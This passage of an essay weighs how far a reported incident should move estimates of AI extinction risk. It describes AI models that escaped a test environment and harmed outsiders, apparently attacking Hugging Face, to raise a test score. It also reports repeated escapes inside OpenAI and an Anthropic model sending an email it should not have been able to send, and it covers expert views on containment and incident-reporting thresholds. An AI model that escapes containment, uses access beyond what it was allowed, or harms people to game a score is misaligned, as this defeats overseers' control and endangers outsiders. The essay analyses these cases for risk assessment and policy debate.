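Many people accepted that the incident happened but still rejected the larger claim about extinction. *AI Threats This Week* (2026), from the small independent site WPS News, said the new evidence showed that AI agents can get around human restrictions, but that the much larger claim that this leads to extinction remained unproven. Philip Ball made the same objection when he asked, "so that's it?"

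A single incident can raise the probability of a story only so far. The reader in the earlier example put the story of an escaped AI and its virus at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. If an incident convinces this reader that an AI will certainly escape, the probability doubles to 1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, but it can't go any higher until the reader also changes their mind about the virus.

The incident might change the later estimates a little. It showed that models would harm outsiders to reach a goal without being told to, and a reader who had thought that impossible should now find other kinds of harm more likely. But the models acted to raise a test score, not to gain power. They behaved more like Norbert Wiener's machine that wins the war game on points than like Skynet, so the incident supports warnings about badly specified goals more than it supports stories about machines that come to hate people.

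Experts drew different lessons about containment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from "much more powerful models" if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied, in effect, that OpenAI hadn't really tried to contain it. The test environment wasn't sealed off, whereas nuclear plants, whose systems she used to audit, often have no physical connection to the internet. If she is right, the incident is evidence of weak security, and better security might prevent the next one.

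An OpenAI employee gave Booth a reason to think security alone won't be enough. The employee said that similar incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that although staff tried to fix each weakness, they couldn't anticipate everything "a creative AI can do". Anthropic had a similar case in April, when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from a model that shouldn't have been able to send one. Repeated escapes at several companies are better evidence of a general problem than a single escape, but they are evidence only about the first step of the story.

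A contained failure could even make someone less worried. Hugging Face noticed the attack, the harm was limited, and companies and governments had a chance to improve their defences. If AI causes small failures before large ones, people will have time to learn. Someone who had expected the first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery might reasonably lower their estimate of the risk of extinction.

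The policies that follow most directly from the incident are also modest. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version his colleagues first passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that the final version would have let the company hide it. Someone can want to lower that threshold without believing AI will kill everyone, just as Engagious's participants supported regulation whether or not they feared catastrophe. A campaigner who wants an international ban on superintelligence still has to persuade such people of the rest of the catastrophe story.
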